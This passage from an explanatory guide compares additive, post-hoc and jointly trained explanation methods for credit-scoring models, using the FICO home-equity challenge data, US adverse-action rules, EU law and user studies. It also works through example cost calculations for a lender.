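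A conflict of interest is another reason to change approach, even if the explanation passes every check. Suppose a lender doesn't want to admit how much debt matters. For an applicant with high debt, it can choose a background of people who also have high debt, which makes the SHAP value of debt 0. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that this kind of freedom lets providers choose explanations that suit them without anyone noticing. Outsiders can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, so the paper recommends testing the decisions themselves. A regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in debt. Publishing an additive model would also remove much of the lender's freedom, because anyone could recalculate the score.

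Rudin's statement to the Senate forum proposes a stricter rule, which would ban black boxes for decisions such as home loans and bail unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. A lender's choice would then depend on the measured difference in accuracy between the black box and the interpretable model, however well its explainer performs on these checks.

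## Choosing a position for a credit-scoring model

A lender can work through the whole decision on public data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against their homes, and invited researchers to build explainable models of default. Each record has 23 features from credit-bureau files, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts and the share of credit limits in use. An applicant counts as a defaulter if any payment became at least 90 days late within the first 24 months.

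About half of these applicants defaulted, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* that somebody had already screened them for risk, using a rule not included with the data. The error rates therefore don't apply to an ordinary lender, but the comparison between models is still useful.

### Step 1: What the explanation must do, and for whom

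Loan officers need explanations that help them catch errors, while refused applicants need to know why the lender turned them down. Most of the legal duties concern applicants.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with credit risk is unclear, but listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a stated reason.

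A lender's reasons must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The sample forms list common reasons, but according to the instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking the closest one is insufficient if it was not the factor used. For example, a lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

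This duty is still in force, although regulators have changed some related rules and guidance. The CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusals in May 2025, including one on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). But the circulars only interpreted the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B, according to the text of the other circular (reproduced by Justia, 2024). Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but the three main changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* do not concern the statement of reasons.

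Under the CFPB commentary, a lender can select reasons from a score in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant did worst relative to the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant's late payments add 2.0 points of risk and a short credit history adds 1.8, while the averages for people who just passed are 1.2 and 0.3. The late payments add more risk, but the credit history comes first in the letter because it is 1.5 points above its average, while the late payments are only 0.8 above theirs. Another way is to compare the applicant with the average for all applicants.

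For an additive model without pair terms, these gaps equal the Shapley values with the comparison group as the background. A black box has no separate score for each factor, so a lender that uses SHAP to select reasons is imitating the method. The lender should fill in unknown features independently of the known ones, so that the letter cites only features the model uses.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), after a mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the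 customer's data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to describe how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act when a decision based on one significantly affects a person. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

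It is less clear when this right starts. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that obligations on listed high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 may therefore have kept its original date of August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are among those delayed. A lender should prepare the explanation now, since the GDPR already requires something similar.

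Colorado's new law concerns the data behind a decision more than the reasoning. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used in refusing them, and let them correct errors.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Additive model | Jointly trained or post-hoc explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
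| US statement of reasons | In force | Take the reasons from the model's terms | Possible if tests show that the reasons match the factors the model used |
| GDPR explanation | In force | Describe the main terms and show the effect of different data | Change the applicant's data and report the new result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Start date unclear | Describe the main terms and the score's role in the decision | Possible if tests support the stated main elements |
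| Colorado | From 1 January 2027 | List the input data | List the input data |

None of these duties requires an interpretable-by-design model. But the American accuracy standard makes a post-hoc explainer riskier, because the lender must know that the explainer named the right factors.

### Step 2: Compare a readable model with the best black box

A team led from Duke University, which included Cynthia Rudin, entered an interpretable model in the FICO contest. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain that they saw no reason to build a black box because every feature already had a clear meaning, and they expected most algorithms to perform about equally well on such data.

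The model divides each feature into intervals and assigns points to each interval. One feature, the external risk estimate, combines several other indicators of risk, and higher values mean lower risk. A value below 64 adds 1.799 points, a value from 64 to 70 adds 1.017, and a value of 81 or more subtracts 1.094.

FICO wanted the predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain features rose. The Duke team achieved this by building the points from steps. An applicant with a value of 33 is below all four cut-offs (64, 71, 76 and 81) and receives

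0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799

The last number applies to everyone whose value is known. Training can't make the other four negative, and an applicant with a higher value is below fewer cut-offs, so a higher value can never add risk.

The model then sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group's points give a probability of default, and a weighted sum of the ten probabilities gives the final score. Features in the same group can interact, so the model is slightly more flexible than a sum of single-feature curves. The team also tested a strictly additive version. The table gives averages over ten test sets, from Chen and colleagues (2021).

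| Model | Features | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer additive model | Intervals | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Strictly additive version | Intervals | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost | Intervals | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | Intervals | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | Intervals | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | Original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression | Original | 69.9% | 0.771 |

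The Duke model made six fewer errors per thousand applicants than XGBoost, the most accurate black box. That lead is too small to be reliable. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of the 10,000 applicants, the margin of error would also be about six per thousand. But the results are good evidence that the readable model is little or no less accurate than these black boxes.

The intervals raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which is surprising because boosted trees find their own cut-offs. The XGBoost model that used the original features may have been poorly tuned. A lender that repeats the comparison should choose the intervals using only the training records. The Duke team picked cut-offs that separated defaulters from other applicants, and doing this with test records would make every model that used those cut-offs look more accurate than it is.

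The contest has become a popular story about unnecessary black boxes. INFORMS's summary of Rudin's 2026 keynote says the organisers told contestants to build black boxes and then explain them. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* gives the same account and adds that one team "did not follow the rules".

Other accounts are less dramatic. When FICO announced the winners, it said it had asked for both high accuracy and explainability, and did not mention requiring a black box. In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote only that the guidelines "did not necessarily ask for" a readable model. They also wondered whether FICO would want one, since a company may prefer to keep its formula secret.

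The first prize also went to a readable model. Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* describes IBM's winning entry as six questions, with an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUC of 0.62. The judges had scored how useful the explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to read. The AUC is puzzlingly low. About half of the applicants defaulted, so even a bare yes or no with 71.8% accuracy would have an AUC of about 0.72. Accuracy is the better comparison here, and IBM's model made 20 more errors per thousand applicants than Duke's.

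There is less evidence about jointly trained explainers on this data. ViaSHAP, the network that predicts with its own Shapley values, had a slightly lower AUC than an ordinary network of the same design on a version of this dataset. Its test sets were different, so its AUC is not comparable with Duke's.

All these black boxes are older than the best tabular foundation models, which usually beat additive models on public benchmarks. A lender choosing in late 2026 should add one of these newer models to the comparison. Defaults are noisy, so the gap between it and an additive model may be small, but the 2018 contest can't establish that because it didn't include such models.

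A lender can also use Duke's model to find reasons for an individual refusal. For one sample applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the two groups of factors that add most to the score are late payments (1.973 points) and length of credit history (1.947). The software lists the two largest factors in each group. Both credit history factors concern the average age of the applicant's accounts (below 48 months and below 69 months), so a refusal letter would contain three different reasons, not four. The software ranks factors by their points alone, so to use the method in the CFPB commentary, the lender would first have to subtract the average points for its comparison group.

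### Step 3: Turn the accuracy gap into loans and money

If the additive model is as accurate as the best black box, the lender gains nothing from the black box and should choose the additive model. Suppose instead that a foundation model is more accurate. The figures in the table are assumed and do not come from the FICO data.

| Assumption, per 10,000 applicants | Value |
|---|---|
| Extra defaulters that the additive model approves | 30 |
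| Extra good borrowers that the additive model refuses | 70 |
| Loss on each wrongly granted loan | $8,000 |
| Profit lost on each wrongly refused loan | $1,000 |
| Applicants refused by the black box | 5,000 |
| Share of its refusal letters with a wrong main reason | 4% |

The additive model makes 100 more errors, a gap of one percentage point. These errors cost

30 × $8,000 + 70 × $1,000 = $310,000

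The black box with a post-hoc explainer sends 5,000 × 4% = 200 letters with a wrong main reason. Assuming that the additive model's letters contain no such mistakes, the two options cost the same if each wrong letter costs

$310,000 / 200 = $1,550

The additive model is cheaper if the average wrong letter costs more than this, counting complaints, corrections and any penalties. If only 1% of the letters were wrong, the break-even cost would rise to $6,200. The lender therefore needs to estimate how often its explainer is wrong, which it can do by altering the cited features and rerunning the model.

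With these costs, the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default exceeds 1/9, or about 11%, because at that probability the expected loss from default equals the expected profit from repayment. The accuracies from the FICO contest weight both kinds of error equally, so they would be a poor basis for this calculation.

The calculation also leaves out what applicants lose. A good borrower who is refused may pay more elsewhere, and someone given a wrong reason may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. Chen and colleagues describe a credit-bureau customer who is praised for low credit use and warned about having fewer than five open accounts. The customer can't tell whether opening more accounts would help. A lender that counts only its own costs will tend to undervalue accurate explanations.

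### Step 4: Test the explanation on its readers

An exact explanation helps little if people misread it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants could see how it calculated its predictions. People who saw the calculation of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation did not make people more likely to follow the model when it was right, and it made them worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong. The researchers suspect that participants had too much information to take in.

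Professionals can have trouble too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used graphs from additive models and SHAP plots. Many trusted the graphs and plots too much, and few could accurately describe what these showed. Some of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML, the additive-model software in the study, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

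These experiments weaken the argument that people will catch a model's errors once they can see how it works. A loan officer with five minutes per application may miss the kind of error that pneumonia experts may well find by studying a graph for weeks, such as the asthma problem. The experiments don't favour black boxes, though, because people misread SHAP plots as well as additive models.

Shorter explanations may help. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) started with a readable formula for loan default that used 42 features. Cutting it to about six features lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases, only from 0.886 to 0.885. Converting the shorter formula into a point scorecard reduced the area to 0.329. The scorecard split every feature at its median, so a carefully designed one would probably do better,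 but a lender needs to test the version that people will use.

In the same study, 36 people saw several forms of the loan and fraud models. They correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of their answers. Respondents from finance and risk preferred a rule written in words in 57% of cases, while AI researchers preferred scorecards or simple counts in 72%. AI researchers may therefore be poor judges of what loan officers want, though the sample was small and stated preferences don't show which form leads to better decisions.

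One of these rules predicts default when, among other conditions, the total interest received is high and the last payment is low. A lender learns those amounts only after granting a loan, so the rule can't score new applicants. Readers could find this problem in a rule with seven conditions by asking when each feature becomes known, but they could easily miss it among 42 features.

Feature names also matter. Few applicants would know that "Net Fraction Revolving Burden", a feature in the FICO data, means the balance on credit cards and similar accounts divided by the credit limit. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, suggest selecting the ten most predictive features and keeping the five that people understand best. They have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help readers.

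The lender can run its own experiment with loan officers. It could plant mistakes in old applications, such as a misplaced decimal point, and show half the officers only the model's score and the other half the score with its explanation. It would then compare the share of mistakes each group catches. With 20 officers in each group and five mistakes per officer, if one group caught 60% and the other 40%, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The true margin would be somewhat wider because some officers are more careful than others.

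Data errors are a realistic test of each position. Rudin describes a man who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, and calculates that if each of 137 factors has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of records would contain at least one mistake. With FICO's 23 features, the figure would be about 21% at the same error rate.

The lender should ask applicants what they would change after reading the letter, make those changes in their records, and run the model again. If the score hardly moves, the letter has misled them, even if it meets the legal standard.

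### Step 5: Consider a mixture

If the additive model is less accurate than a black box, the lender can use a foundation model to help choose its pair terms, as in TabDistill, and still make decisions with the additive model. In tests by Jia and colleagues on regression datasets, an explainable boosting machine with four pair terms chosen this way had an average rank of 2.26, better than XGBoost (3.30) but worse than the foundation model TabPFN (1.63). The FICO data have 23 features and 253 possible pairs, far more than those datasets, so the lender would have to check that the method still works.

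Pair terms may not help much on the FICO data, because Duke's strictly additive version was almost as accurate as the more flexible one. If a foundation model did better, the lender could add the suggested pairs one at a time and keep those that improved predictions on held-out records. The black box would then not be used in any decision, and the lender could still base its refusal letters on the additive model's terms.

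A lender can also let the additive model decide the clear cases and pass the difficult ones to a black box or a loan officer. With a threshold of 30%, the toy lender's additive model made 230 more errors per thousand applicants than the black box. All the extra errors were on people with exactly one problem, whose risk the additive model estimated at 33%. Passing everyone with an estimated risk between 20% and 40% to the black box removes these errors, but that group is half of all applicants. A real lender would usually have fewer applicants with the same score and could choose a narrower band.

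This arrangement makes the explanations harder to write. The CFPB commentary covers a similar case, in which an applicant's score falls into a grey band and a loan officer then refuses the loan. The lender must give reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment, and giving more than four in total is again unlikely to help. If the second stage is a black box, the lender still needs a reliable explainer for it. The applicants refused at that stage may be the most likely to complain because they came close to approval.

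The band can also miss important errors, because an additive model may be confident and wrong. Before adopting this mixture, the lender should run both models on past applicants and count how many of the black box's improvements fall inside the band. If most fall outside it, the additive model is more likely to be missing a pair term, and adding that term is the better remedy.

Based on the published FICO results, the lender should use an additive model for every decision. It should reconsider only if a current foundation model makes enough fewer errors to outweigh the harm from wrong explanations, and if adding pair terms to the additive model cannot match that improvement.

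### How other conditions change the choice

**Images.** To value houses from photographs, the lender could start with a concept bottleneck if surveyors could label concepts such as roof damage in each photograph. Otherwise, it could use an ordinary network and look for errors with a post-hoc explainer, but if the explainer highlighted the roof, that would not prove that the network based its valuation on the roof.

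Loan officers' free-text notes may contain facts that the table lacks. A language model could turn each note into named columns, such as "lost a job in the past year", for an additive model to use, and people could check a sample of these columns against the notes. If this conversion loses too much information, a jointly trained selector could keep the relevant phrases instead. The lender would then need to test whether the selector's choice of phrases encodes the prediction in a way that readers can't see.

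**A bought-in model.** If the lender can only send records to another company's model and receive scores, it has to use a post-hoc explainer, and the safest method is to change one fact in a record at a time. According to the CFPB commentary, an American lender does not meet its duty to give specific reasons for a refusal by disclosing the standard list of key factors that comes with a credit score. If late payments led to the refusal, the lender has to say so in its letter. Before it signs the contract, the lender should therefore negotiate for the model's inputs and enough queries to check its reasons.

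A lender with a large archive of loan officers' written reasons can train a network to predict and explain together. This is most attractive when the input is text, which would lose detail if converted to a table. But the network may learn to write the reasons an officer would give while basing its predictions on other information. If the data is tabular, the lender could get more from the archive by using it to find features missing from an additive model.

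The table compares the positions and the two mixtures.

| Position | Accuracy cost | Fidelity | Data needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | None detected on the FICO data; often larger against current foundation models | Exact for the score | Outcomes and columns with clear meanings | Control of training |
| Concept bottleneck | None on knee X-rays; several percentage points on birds | Exact after the concept scores, but those scores may carry extra information | Outcomes and concept labels | Control of training |
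| Jointly trained explainer | Often small; larger if the explanation omits what the predictor needs | Varies, so each model needs testing | Outcomes; written explanations also need human-written examples | Control of training |
| Post-hoc explainer | None | Depends on the method, settings and question; exact for a single altered record | Background records for SHAP; no new labels | Queries; some methods need the model's internals |
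| Additive model with pair terms found by a black box | Same as an additive model, or lower if the new terms help | Exact for the score | Same as an additive model | Control of the additive model's training and queries to the black box |
| Additive model that passes on hard cases | Between those of its two parts | Exact for cases it decides; otherwise depends on the second stage | Outcomes and past cases for setting the band | Control of the additive model's training, and a black box or loan officer for the rest |
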